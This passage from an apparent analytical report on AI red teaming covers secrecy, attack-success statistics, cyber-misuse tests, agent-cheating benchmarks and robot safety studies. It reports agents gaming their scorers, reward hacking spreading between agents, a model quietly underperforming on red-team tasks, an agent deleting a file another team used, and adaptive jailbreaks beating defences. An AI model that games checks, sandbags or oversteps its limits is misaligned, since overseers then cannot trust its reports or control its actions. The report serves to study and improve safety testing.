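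It is hard to tell from outside whom an AI company's red team reports to. Gillespie and colleagues note that red teamers may work in a responsible-AI group, a trust and safety division or a legal department. The US Navy's submarine analysts answered to an official who could order corrections, but neither Microsoft's nor OpenAI's account names anyone who can make a product team accept a finding.

Most practitioners in the Data & Society study wanted red teaming done just before release, after other checks, whereas military users wanted it early, before money and careers depended on a plan. Pravin, who worked on responsible AI in industry, reasoned that testers only then know exactly what the product is for. Jasmine's team held a full exercise only for major releases, because repeating it for every change of settings would have been expensive and slowed down experiments. Her argument is sound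 for small changes, but if a new product is tested only just before release, the most serious findings may arrive when accepting them would delay the launch.

The Pentagon had a poor record of following up on red-team findings, but its inspector general could at least use a list of them to check what had happened to each. Outsiders have no such list for Microsoft or OpenAI.

The last condition is that the red team is free to question the product itself. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) repeats the complaint that AI testers concentrate on the model, and calls for red teams at seven stages of a system's life, from the first idea to retirement. At the first stage, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI, who might suffer if the product succeeded, and what the system must never do.

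Part of this complaint doesn't fit Microsoft, whose testers attack whole products and often combine weaknesses in several components. The rest is harder to answer, because both companies' procedures start with a system that somebody has already decided to build, as did those of the military's product teams. Clarity, which Microsoft released together with RAMPART, is supposed to help engineers examine their design assumptions before they write any code. The questions come earlier, but the people answering them still want to build the product, which is the same weakness the British "red team mindset" has.

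Majumdar and colleagues have no evidence that a red team at the ideas stage would change more decisions. They support their case mainly with examples from security and military history. Singh and colleagues also want red teams to look beyond the model, but their support is not fully independent, because Majumdar and Pendleton helped them with a grant application.

### Theatre, values and labour

Feffer and colleagues compared six red-teaming exercises, on Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude and the models at DEF CON. The organisers differed in what they looked for, who did the testing and what they published. They published examples of the harmful behaviour they found for only three of the six exercises, and released all the attacks for only one. Companies usually disclosed what they paid crowdworkers but not what they spent on experts.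 Feffer and colleagues concluded that offering such a vague practice as the answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", a term for measures that make people feel safe without protecting them.

Feffer and colleagues found the six cases by searching public reports and news stories. They acknowledge that their evidence is about disclosure and that companies may do effective work in private. From outside, a company that fixed every problem privately could look the same as one that fixed none. The cases therefore do not show that red teaming fails, but they give outsiders good reason to put little weight on a bare statement that it took place. Feffer and colleagues also drew up questions for organisers, including who is in charge of each mitigation and how anyone will know whether it works. A company that published its answers to those two questions would address much of the objection.

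Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research, are more concerned with whose judgment the tests reflect. Early social media companies asked their own engineers to decide what was harmful, and often underestimated the abuse that women and minorities received. AI companies could repeat the mistake if they choose their categories of harm in private. Written guidance doesn't remove the problem. Pravin complained that a crowdworker who has to apply a company's definition of harm must set aside his own values, though those values may be the reason for hiring people from different backgrounds.

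How much a red team's makeup matters depends on the harm. Feffer and colleagues distinguish risks that nearly everyone recognises, such as leaking private data, from those that people define differently, such as unfairness. Nearly everyone would agree that a home robot shouldn't unlock the door for a burglar, but people may disagree about whether it should tell a parent what a teenager said in private. A team made up of engineers in one city may not notice that disagreement.

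Gillespie and colleagues base their warnings about working conditions on earlier research into content moderation and similar jobs, not on a new study of red teamers. In *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024) point out that repeated exposure to violent or hateful material has harmed moderators and crowdworkers. Red teamers also help create such material, which adds to the strain. Some are probably harmed too, but how many is unknown.

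There is better evidence that working conditions affect the findings. Anthropic's crowdworkers used templates because the terms of the job rewarded speed. Emma, an academic who tested models for several companies, tested each one in more depth and learned from it, but she had a salary and did not depend on the work. A company that pays by the task will probably get a lot of shallow attacks, whatever instructions it gives.

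### Secrecy

Companies often require testers to sign nondisclosure agreements. Zhang and colleagues complain that these agreements make red teaming hard to study. The group includes Lama Ahmad, who leads red teaming at OpenAI, and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded Microsoft's AI red team. Three academics argue in Fast Company Middle East's *We need a better way to find AI's dangerous flaws* that a company can quietly ignore what its own testers find, and that OpenAI's agreements stop outside testers from telling anyone what they find. They want companies to pay for testing throughout a product's life and to publish all results of tests done after release.

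According to the Data & Society study, contracted testers often chose not to raise a safety problem with the company that had hired them, because they might later want to write or speak about it and feared breaking their agreement. If so, the agreements kept companies from learning about some of the problems they were paying testers to find. However, the study lists only three interviewees as contracted testers, so "often" may refer to very few people.

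Confidentiality makes a developer more willing to show outsiders an unfinished model, with its trade secrets, because they can't describe it to a competitor. The three academics accept that there is a case for secrecy before release, so the dispute is about what happens afterwards.

Published findings can also help attackers. Anthropic withheld the details of its tests for national security risks in Claude 2 because it considered them too sensitive. This concern is a strong reason to withhold findings about weapons, but it does little to justify withholding the finding that a model draws every nurse as a white woman. A company that must publish every embarrassing result may also order easier or fewer tests, as some organisations already did with conventional security tests.

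Computer security has a compromise called coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the company first, gives it time to fix the flaw, and then publishes. In Zero Day Quest, Microsoft similarly encourages researchers to publish their findings once it has patched the flaw. This is harder to do with AI models. Zhì, an expert on AI risk who spoke to Singh and colleagues, pointed out that such models have no "definitive patch", so waiting for a complete fix could delay publication forever. A company could still publish the type of weakness, its severity and the result of the retest without explaining how to exploit it.

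## What AI red-team tests can measure

Red teams that test AI models often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour. Developers use these rates to argue that a new model is safer than the last one, or that a mitigation has worked. But a rate is harder to interpret than a single finding, such as a video proving that a home robot can unlock the door for a stranger. A success rate of 2% means little until the reader knows what the testers counted as a success, how they chose their attacks and who judged the results.

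Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, looked at well-known studies of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get an AI model to do what its developer has trained or instructed it not to do. They found that researchers had compared rates that measured different things.

### One attempt or many

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent. The chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

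1 − (1 − p)^k

With a 1% chance per attempt, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |

A tester can raise a success rate by allowing more attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own jailbreak and 31% for a rival method. The study's own method had 392 attempts at each harmful request, and any success counted, while the rival was judged on a single answer. With 392 attempts, even a method that works on 1% of attempts would succeed at least once about 98% of the time.

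Chouldechova and colleagues then put 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2, an early model from Meta, without using a jailbreak. They repeated each request 50 times, with the model set to vary its answers widely. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a successful attack. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different grader. Llama 2 is now very old, but repeating a request gives any model that varies its answers more chances to produce one that counts as a success.

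The average rate can also hide differences between requests. Two models could each give a forbidden answer in 1% of attempts across the same 100 requests. The first might have a 1% chance of answering each request, while the second always answers one request and never answers the other 99. An attacker who tries every request 100 times would get a forbidden answer to about 63 of the requests from the first model, but to only one from the second.

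### What a test without failures shows

If a product passes every trial, its failure rate could still be above zero. To find a sensible upper limit, statisticians ask how high the rate could be before an unbroken run of successes became surprising. At 95% confidence, the limit is the value of p for which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

where n is the number of trials. For small p, this gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the failure rate is probably below about 1%, because a product that failed 1% of the time would get through 300 trials without a failure only about one time in 20.

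A limit of 1% is not very reassuring for a product that people use all day. If 10,000 home robots each carry out ten commands a day, a failure rate of 0.9% would mean 900 failures a day, and 300 clean trials would not rule out that rate. To show that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about 3 million clean trials. Software tests can include that many, but a robot that completed one physical trial every minute, day and night, would take almost six years.

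The rule also holds only if the trials are a random sample of the situations that matter. Tests using three hundred commands from adults in a quiet laboratory do not measure how often a product fails when a child shouts over a television.

### Attackers who learn

Both formulas assume that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. A real attacker reads each refusal, rewrites the request and tries again, so the chance of success can rise as the attack goes on. If only one wording in a million works, random trials would almost never include it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time and post it online for others. The formula for repeated attempts can also exaggerate the danger. If a model always refuses a given request in the same way, asking 100 times achieves no more than asking once.

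*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed that attacks succeed far more often when they are adapted to the defence. The group, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and against instructions hidden in the text that a model reads. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two defences let through as few as 1% of a standard set of attacks, but more than 95% when the attacker could keep revising.

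These were research defences rather than complete commercial products. The group gave its attackers plenty of computing power and chose the method most likely to beat each defence, so an ordinary criminal would do worse. Still, a company that tests or retests a defence only with old attacks learns mostly whether it stops those attacks.

Some testers measure the time or money an attacker needs instead of counting attempts. In the spring of 2026, GAO's covert testers used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to plan attacks on people or the electrical grid. They got a feasible plan from each in under 12 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026).

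That result is compatible with a low failure rate per attempt. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a 1.4% chance of failing on a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons. If attempts were independent, at least one of 50 would have about an even chance of succeeding. GAO tested earlier models and different harms, so its result doesn't confirm this figure, but it shows what persistent testers could achieve.

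*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to break a model's safeguards reliably. In the same tests on four models, less than $300 was enough to break Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5, but the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood the attacks. A cost estimate is more useful than an attack success rate for deciding whether a safeguard would stop a bored teenager or a well-funded group, though the cost can fall quickly once somebody publishes a better attack.

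### Estimating what nobody found

A list of findings doesn't show how many flaws the red team missed. If two teams test the same product separately, their overlap gives a rough estimate. Suppose one team reports 40 flaws, the other reports 30, and 12 flaws appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it was equally good at finding every other flaw, its 30 findings are 30% of the total, so there are about 100:

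40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Between them the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, which leaves about 42 that neither found.

Ecologists use this method, capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. Software engineers have used it to estimate the defects left after an inspection, as *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies it to incomplete records of what AI systems have done.

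The estimate is too low if both teams tend to find the same flaws. Suppose the product has 200 flaws, and both teams consist of computer security specialists, who can spot only 60 of them. One team finds 40 of the 60 and the other finds 30, with 20 found by both by chance. The formula gives 40 × 30 / 20 = 60 flaws. The teams have found 50 different flaws, so they report that about ten remain, when the true number is 150. A third team of security specialists would make the estimate look more reliable without correcting it. A nurse or a parent of small children might find some of the 140 flaws that the specialists can't spot.

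Dividing up the work has the opposite effect. If one team looks for privacy problems and the other for physical dangers, they will share few findings and the formula will overestimate the total. False findings also inflate the estimate. If six of the second team's 30 findings are mistakes that nobody else reported, the proper estimate is 40 × 24 / 12 = 80 flaws rather than 100.

Someone also has to decide which findings are the same, which is harder with an AI model than with ordinary software because two wordings that produce the same forbidden answer may exploit one weakness or two. If a stricter reviewer accepts only eight of the 12 matches, the estimate rises from 100 to 150. The method is best used to warn a company that it has probably missed many weaknesses, and a low estimate is a poor reason to stop looking for more.

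A company with one red team can use the Good–Turing estimate to judge how likely its next successful attack is to reveal a new weakness. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) explains the method with a zoologist counting species. The share of observations that belong to species seen exactly once estimates the chance that the next animal will belong to a new species. If a red team's log contains 200 successful attacks, and ten of them each exploit a weakness that appears nowhere else in the log, there is about a 5% chance that the next success will reveal a new weakness. This applies only if the team keeps using the same methods, because different methods may find weaknesses that the current ones rarely reveal.

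### Scale AI's test of cyber misuse

In September 2026 Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, tested six models with 1,849 requests for help with cyberattacks. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) published the results in November in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*. People wrote the requests, which covered eight kinds of attack capability and used 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Each request was a single message. An AI grader recorded a violation if the answer was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on.

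The worst performer was an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It committed a violation on 44% of the requests. Every closed model from the leading developers stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%, or fewer than 19 requests.

Scale sells this kind of testing to AI developers, other companies and public bodies, so it benefits if readers conclude that models need more of it. But the gap between 44% and 1% is far too large to be due to chance. With 1,849 requests, chance would move the 44% by only about two percentage points either way.

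The test was narrower than Scale recommends. Oathout and colleagues advise testers to score whole conversations, because attackers split a job into harmless-looking pieces, and to test models as agents that write and run code. A test of single messages covers neither. Oathout and colleagues also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure, since most people who ask for security help are defenders. A model that refused every request would score 0% for violations but would be useless to those defenders.

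### Gray Swan's test of cheating

Gray Swan's tracker includes a test of how often AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools, cheat on ordinary work. The agent gets a job and an opportunity to cheat, for example by tampering with the program that scores it, but nobody attacks it. In one scenario, an agent had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The test is closer to a benchmark than to red teaming under the definitions used earlier, because Gray Swan wrote the scenarios in advance.

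*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company ran 20 models through 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, repeating each variant five times. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
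| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The models at the two extremes clearly differ, but the order near the top is less certain. Gray Swan gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5 (a 95% interval or similar). With only 25 scenarios, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%, about the same as a model that cheated occasionally in all of them. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, which helps buyers tell these cases apart. That matters because the first problem might be easy to avoid. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

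The amount of cheating a test finds depends on how thoroughly reviewers check the records. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) reviewed the records of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity puzzles and found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs. An earlier review of the same puzzles by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found it in 0.3% of records. Part of the gap exists because the NIST figure includes failed runs and covers different models, but NIST also warned that its reviewers might have missed cases. Strict warnings against cheating also reduced the rate in Kouremetis's test, from 33.0% to 8.5%.

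How an agent behaves alone may also be a poor guide to how it behaves in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so, and 94% cheated if they saw that the teammate's work had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Testing one agent is therefore no substitute for testing a product in which dozens work together.

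### Human and automated testers

In automated red teaming, one AI model generates attacks on another and often judges the results. This can produce a large number of attacks, but it doesn't guarantee coverage, which *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes as a view of a system's whole "harm surface". Nobody has a complete map of that surface, so in practice testers measure coverage against a list. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, counts how many of six threat categories produce at least one finding. Like a benchmark, such a list leaves out any harm that nobody has thought of.

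Running the same tool again may add little. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target* (2026) reports 400 automated attacks on one deliberately weak computer system. Google's Gemini Flash-Lite fully broke in on 85% of its runs. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini did so on 56%, but took 98 different routes in 100 runs. The reliable attacker is better for retesting whether a known weakness is still there, while the varied one is probably more useful for finding unknown weaknesses.

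People seem to have been better than programs at inventing attacks, at least until recently. In a contest held by Nasr and colleagues, more than 500 participants beat every defence they faced, including in cases where a fixed set of known attacks had failed completely. In *AutoRedTeamer* (2025), the best machine-invented attack succeeded 48% of the time, while two established methods designed by people succeeded 63% and 60% of the time. Adding the machine's attacks to the human-designed ones still improved the results. Models have become much more capable since then, so the human lead may have shrunk or disappeared. Even so, there is still reason to use both, because a person and a program are less likely than two similar programs to miss the same things.

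Costs are hard to compare. Gray Swan (2025) reported a month-long contest, held with the UK's AI Security Institute, in which people made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times. The prizes came to $171,800, or about $2.80 per success. That figure leaves out the organisers' time, the cost of running the models and the unpaid time of testers who won nothing. Skill also varies widely. In later contest figures from Gray Swan, only 1,179 of 4,508 testers broke any model, so a company that hires three testers at random might well find that none of them can break one.

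Automated attacks can finish in minutes, as they did on the weak computer system, but against a well-defended model they may need thousands of attempts and an expert to tune them. Nasr and colleagues describe the automated methods available in 2025 as slow, expensive and often worse than skilled people. A fair comparison would give automated tools and human testers the same budget and count the serious, distinct weaknesses each found, rather than successful attempts.

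Automation makes grading cheap as well, and here the errors can be large. If a grader catches a share c of the real successes and wrongly flags a share w of the failures, then on average

measured rate = c × true rate + w × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed 50% of the time against each of two models. The grader judges 80% of each model's answers correctly, but it makes different errors on each. On the first model's answers, it catches 76% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of failed ones, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second model's answers, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. A buyer would think the first model was clearly safer.

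False alarms inflate the measured failure rate most when real failures are rare. Suppose a model gives forbidden answers to 10 of 10,000 requests. A grader that catches nine of them but also flags 1% of the harmless answers will count about 109 failures, more than ten times the true number.

Having people check the flagged answers removes most of these false alarms but doesn't catch failures the grader missed. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for this reason. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) used automatic graders but acknowledged that human judgment would have been better, and that for some harms only a specialist can tell whether an answer is dangerous. For example, people who aren't chemists may think an answer about making a poison is dangerous when it is actually wrong.

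A test with poorly chosen requests can give misleading scores even if every response is graded correctly. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly harmful requests about political activity from an earlier study. They judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's rules, while seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. A model could therefore score poorly on that test for helpfully answering acceptable requests.

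Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that OpenAI found its GPT-6 Astra model had quietly underperformed on safety research tasks, including red teaming.

### Why a lower rate may not mean less harm

The harm from attacks on a released product depends on how many attacks people attempt, what share succeed and how much damage each success does. A red-team test usually measures only the success rate, and only for attacks the testers chose. If a company cuts that rate from 5% to 1% while attempts grow from 10,000 to 100,000 a year, successful attacks double from 500 to 1,000.

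The average severity of failures can rise as their frequency falls. A mitigation might stop a thousand rude jokes but leave one set of usable instructions for a crime. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects public complaints about AI agents, and an AI classifier rated 40.7% of its 3,607 reports as negligible and 3.4% as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and people probably post about dramatic failures more than dull ones. But the range of ratings shows why counting failures without considering their severity can mislead.

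Oathout and colleagues point out that when a closed model refuses a request, a criminal can take it to a more permissive open-weight model. The refusal may still be worthwhile if the open model is less capable, since the criminal then gets worse help. If the two models are equally useful for the job, the closed model's lower rate of compliance protects its developer's reputation more than it protects victims.

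The tested version may differ from the one on sale. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of the same underlying model with different safeguards switched on. In one test of biological misuse, an early variant without the separate screening software rarely refused, while every variant with the full safeguards always refused. A company that quotes either result needs to say which configuration it came from.

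Products also change after release. For *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), SecureBio repeatedly put the same 542 biology requests to a range of models over about a month. Most models' scores stayed flat, but the share of harmless requests that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. That change seems to have helped legitimate users, but a customer relying on the launch figures would not have known about it, or about a change for the worse.

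## Laboratory red teaming of robots

A forbidden answer from a language model does harm only when somebody acts on it, which leaves time for a filter to catch it or for the reader to reconsider. A robot acts on its own output. If it sweeps a pan of hot oil off the stove, nobody can undo the movement, and the person standing nearby may be a visitor or a child who never agreed to live with a robot or to help test one.

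A robot's surroundings can also make an ordinary request dangerous. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues) gives the example of handing a hot cup of coffee to a child. A filter that processes only the words "take her the coffee" can't determine whether she is a child or an adult, so testers have to vary the place and the people as well as the command. Each physical trial takes time because somebody must put the objects back, and sometimes replace them, before the next one.

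Robots do harm for different reasons, which need different tests. Someone may give a malicious instruction, or one that the robot misinterprets. The surroundings may contain something the robot handles badly, such as a knife lying across the fruit it is supposed to pick up. A part may break, or the control software may misjudge where the arm is. An outsider may take over the robot through its network connection. Laboratory researchers have concentrated on instructions and surroundings.

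### Changing the instructions

Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, tested whether simulated robots that carry out one wording of a command also carry out another. They gave GPT-4o a picture of the scene and a short description of a task, such as opening a drawer, and asked it for commands that would challenge the robot's understanding of language. In some runs, they also gave GPT-4o the commands the robot had failed to carry out, to get more like them.

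| Simulated tasks | Robot model | Success with the benchmark's wording | Success with GPT-4o's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALVIN, 27 tasks | 3D-Diffuser | 90% | 53% |
| RLBench, 18 tasks | 3D-Diffuser | 79% | 3% |
| Picking up a Coke can | OpenVLA | 76% | 31% |

The drop to 3% probably happened because RLBench's own commands come from templates, so a robot trained on them has had little exposure to normal variation in speech. Some of GPT-4o's commands were also odd, such as one to find a light and "suppress its glow". But OpenVLA also failed when told to use its gripper to gently grasp the can, and the researchers found no clear pattern in its failures, so an owner could not learn which phrases to avoid.

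These figures count commands that the robot failed to carry out, and most such failures would annoy people rather than injure them. Karnik and colleagues looked at safety separately, counting a run as unsafe if an object fell off the table. In two of the four examples they showed, the command itself was unsafe. In the other two it was harmless, such as a request to turn a blue object ten degrees and keep it in place, so a filter for dangerous commands would have let it through. Four examples cannot show how often harmless commands lead to unsafe runs. The researchers suggested adding the failed wordings to the robots' training data but did not test whether that would help.

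In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) from King's College London, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Birmingham gave several highly rated language models robot tasks, including deliberately harmful instructions, and judged the answers. Every model failed. For example, models accepted instructions to take away people's mobility aids, and labelled "mute" people untrustworthy but not "able-bodied" people.

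The models were all available by June 2024, so even the newest is now about two and a half years old, and we can infer little from the result about how often a current model would agree to such things. We also can't work out the old models' failure rates just from knowing that every model failed. Azeem and colleagues built on a framework under which a system that fails a safety evaluation is unsafe to deploy until somebody has found and removed the cause. That rule is demanding for a chatbot but reasonable for a machine that could pull away somebody's walking frame.

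*LEASH* (2026) provides some evidence on newer models. Language models planned a robot's actions, and a gate checked the actions for safety. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna as the planner, between 25 and 33 unsafe actions got past the gate, depending on the set-up. With Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 13 did. Gemini had a strong understanding of space but sometimes ignored the safety policy, so a planner can locate a child correctly and still make an unsafe plan.

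### Changing the surroundings

In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Peking University added one object to a simulated robot arm's scene without changing the command. They first ran the arm through a normal task and recorded where its hand travelled and gripped. They then put an object such as a knife or a wine bottle in one of those places, making sure that the robot could still do the task safely. If the robot did not behave in the unsafe way they were testing for, a program moved the object about a centimetre towards the hand's path and tried again, up to ten times.

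They built 135 such scenes and tested six vision-language-action models on them, with ten trials per scene. The attack success rate ranged from 64.9% for OpenVLA to 95.5% for π0.5, a newer model. Attacks that needed only one mistake, such as knocking over a bottle, succeeded most often. Those that needed a sequence of events, such as turning on a stove and then putting a book on it, succeeded 66% of the time on average.

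The researchers reached 95.5% by putting the knife where they expected the robot's hand to go and moving it if the hand missed, so the figure probably overstates the chance that a robot will grab a knife in an ordinary kitchen. Before any adjustment, a single attempt succeeded between 39% and 57% of the time, depending on the model. In the original scenes, with no added object, one model behaved unsafely in 0.5% of runs. That figure stayed at or below about 5% even when the researchers blurred the camera image or replaced the command with gibberish. The rate of unsafe behaviour in a home is likely to fall somewhere in between, because people leave knives on fruit but do not keep moving them into a robot's way.

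The more capable models were generally easier to lead into danger. OpenVLA had the lowest attack success rate, partly because it often failed at the task. If it never reached the bowl, for example, it couldn't pick up the knife lying on it. An improved version completed 97% of normal tasks instead of 77%, but its attack success rate rose from 65% to 91%. The same update could therefore make a company's robot both more useful and more dangerous. An ordinary test might well miss this, because in 36% to 64% of all runs, depending on the model, the robot finished its task and also did the harm. A tester who checked only whether the bowl had reached the plate would have recorded a success even if the robot had also knocked over a wine bottle.

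Zhang and colleagues also trained a small guard model to recognise danger from the internal signals of π0, one of the robot models, and to halt the arm before the unsafe act. On tasks like those in its training data, the guard cut the attack success rate from 90.9% to 31.4%. On two tasks not in that data, the rate fell from 98.3% to 46.7%. The guard also stopped some harmless work, reducing normal task success by 4 percentage points on the familiar tasks and 10 on the new ones.

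A guard that prevents more than half of the harm is worth having, but a robot that still does the unsafe thing in almost half the attacks on an unfamiliar task is poorly suited to a family kitchen. An attacker who could rearrange the scene after seeing what the guard stopped would probably succeed more often, as Nasr and colleagues found when attacks were adapted to language model defences. Halting can also be dangerous, since an arm that stops while holding a pan over a lit burner may cause a different accident.

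In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) looked for surroundings that make a robot fail even when nobody has arranged the objects to cause failure. They used more than 3,000 demonstrations to train an arm to pick objects off a table, and it succeeded about 65% of the time. Changing the table's height cut this to about 10%, while having a person stand close by made little difference, though an engineer might easily have guessed the reverse.

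Their method, RoboART, tries to predict such results without moving the robot. An image-editing model alters photographs from normal trials, for example by turning the light blue or adding a rubbish bin. A program then measures how unusual each edited picture is compared with the training pictures, as the robot's own control model represents them, and flags the most unusual. The researchers set the threshold so that it flags normal pictures about as often as the robot normally fails, in this case 35% of the time. For a new condition,

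predicted success rate = 1 − share of edited pictures flagged

If RoboART flagged 90 of 100 pictures of a raised table, it would predict a success rate of 10%.

To check the predictions, the researchers ran more than 500 trials on a physical arm, covering twelve conditions and two control models. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one model and 19 for the other. An error of 19 points is too large for deciding whether a robot is safe enough to sell. Some of the error was due to chance, because each condition had only about 20 trials per model, and a robot with a true success rate of 50% could easily score anywhere from 30% to 70% in that many trials. RoboART did better at ranking the conditions from harmless to worst, which is enough for a team to decide what to test first.

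The researchers then collected about an hour of new demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst predicted performance, which were blue light, a blue table and a different table height, and used them to retrain one of the models. When they tested the physical arm again, its success rate in those conditions was two to seven times higher. It was also two to five times higher under other colours of light and table, for which they had collected no new data. Few robot studies find a weakness, try to fix it and then retest the physical robot. But this one measured failed grasps, not injuries, and based on the RedVLA results, a robot that grasps better may also do more damage.

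### Faults in the machine and strangers at the controls

Some dangers depend on the shape of the machine and on what its software can measure. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), researchers let an AI system revise the rules it used to operate a simulated robot arm, and seven of the test runs were unsafe. Replays showed that the rear of the gripper's right finger made the first contact in all seven. This part sits 12 millimetres below the fingertip when the gripper points straight down, and lower when it tilts. The software reported only the position of the tip, so the AI system could not detect how close the rear of the finger was to making contact.

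All seven unsafe runs came from versions that the system had revised to improve itself. The original version had no unsafe runs, but it ran out of requests more often and so grasped less often. The researchers had allowed the system to add a fact to its rules only if a measurement supported it. This sensible precaution excluded invented numbers, but also any fact about the unmeasured finger. The system could still have written a general rule to leave more room, but it had no measurement to show how much. A red team that tested only commands and scenery might see the accidents without finding the cause, so the team needs someone who knows the hardware.

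Remote takeover has had the least attention in this research. Zhang and colleagues list 12 other attack methods for vision-language-action models, which alter commands, camera images, sensor readings, lighting or objects. None involves breaking into the robot's account. Azeem and colleagues describe the danger but draw on crimes involving other devices and on earlier warnings that abusers could use robots, in person or remotely, to watch, intimidate or injure people. The attacker may be a former partner who set up the robot and still has the password.

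Better training of the AI model would do little against an attacker who bypasses the model and sends commands straight to the motors. Speed and force limits built into the robot might still help, if the attacker cannot switch them off. Most evidence on such takeovers comes from faults that security researchers have found in robots already on sale.

### Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini Robotics 2

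Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, a vision-language-action model that can control a whole humanoid robot, on 30 July 2026. Alongside it, the company released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a separate model that plans the work, talks to people and tells Gemini Robotics 2 what to do next. The safety results in the announcements mainly concern the planner, so a good score shows that the planner chose a safe action but does not show whether the robot carried it out safely.

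Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that tests whether the planner refuses unsafe actions, can tell in advance that a task is impossible, and asks a person for help when unsure. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, reported that ER 2 beat its predecessor and other leading models on two further benchmarks, one for obeying safety instructions and one for noticing people nearby.

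Hansen and Xu present those safety scores as a chart, and the exact figures in their text are for abilities that affect safety only indirectly. ER 2 correctly judged which fifth of a task a robot had reached 57.4% of the time, compared with about 20% for guessing. It was 91.3% accurate at finding the moment of an important event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. This is good for a video test, but a one-second delay is long for a robot pouring coffee.

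They also report that ER 2 halted a humanoid robot when a person came near, and resumed work only once the area was clear. They do not say how many trials they ran, so a reader cannot use the rule of three to work out how often the robot might fail to stop. It would also help to know who approached the robot, because Azeem and colleagues cite earlier audits in which person-detection software was more likely to miss children, women and people with darker skin. A robot could have a high average score and still fail to stop for people in some of these groups.

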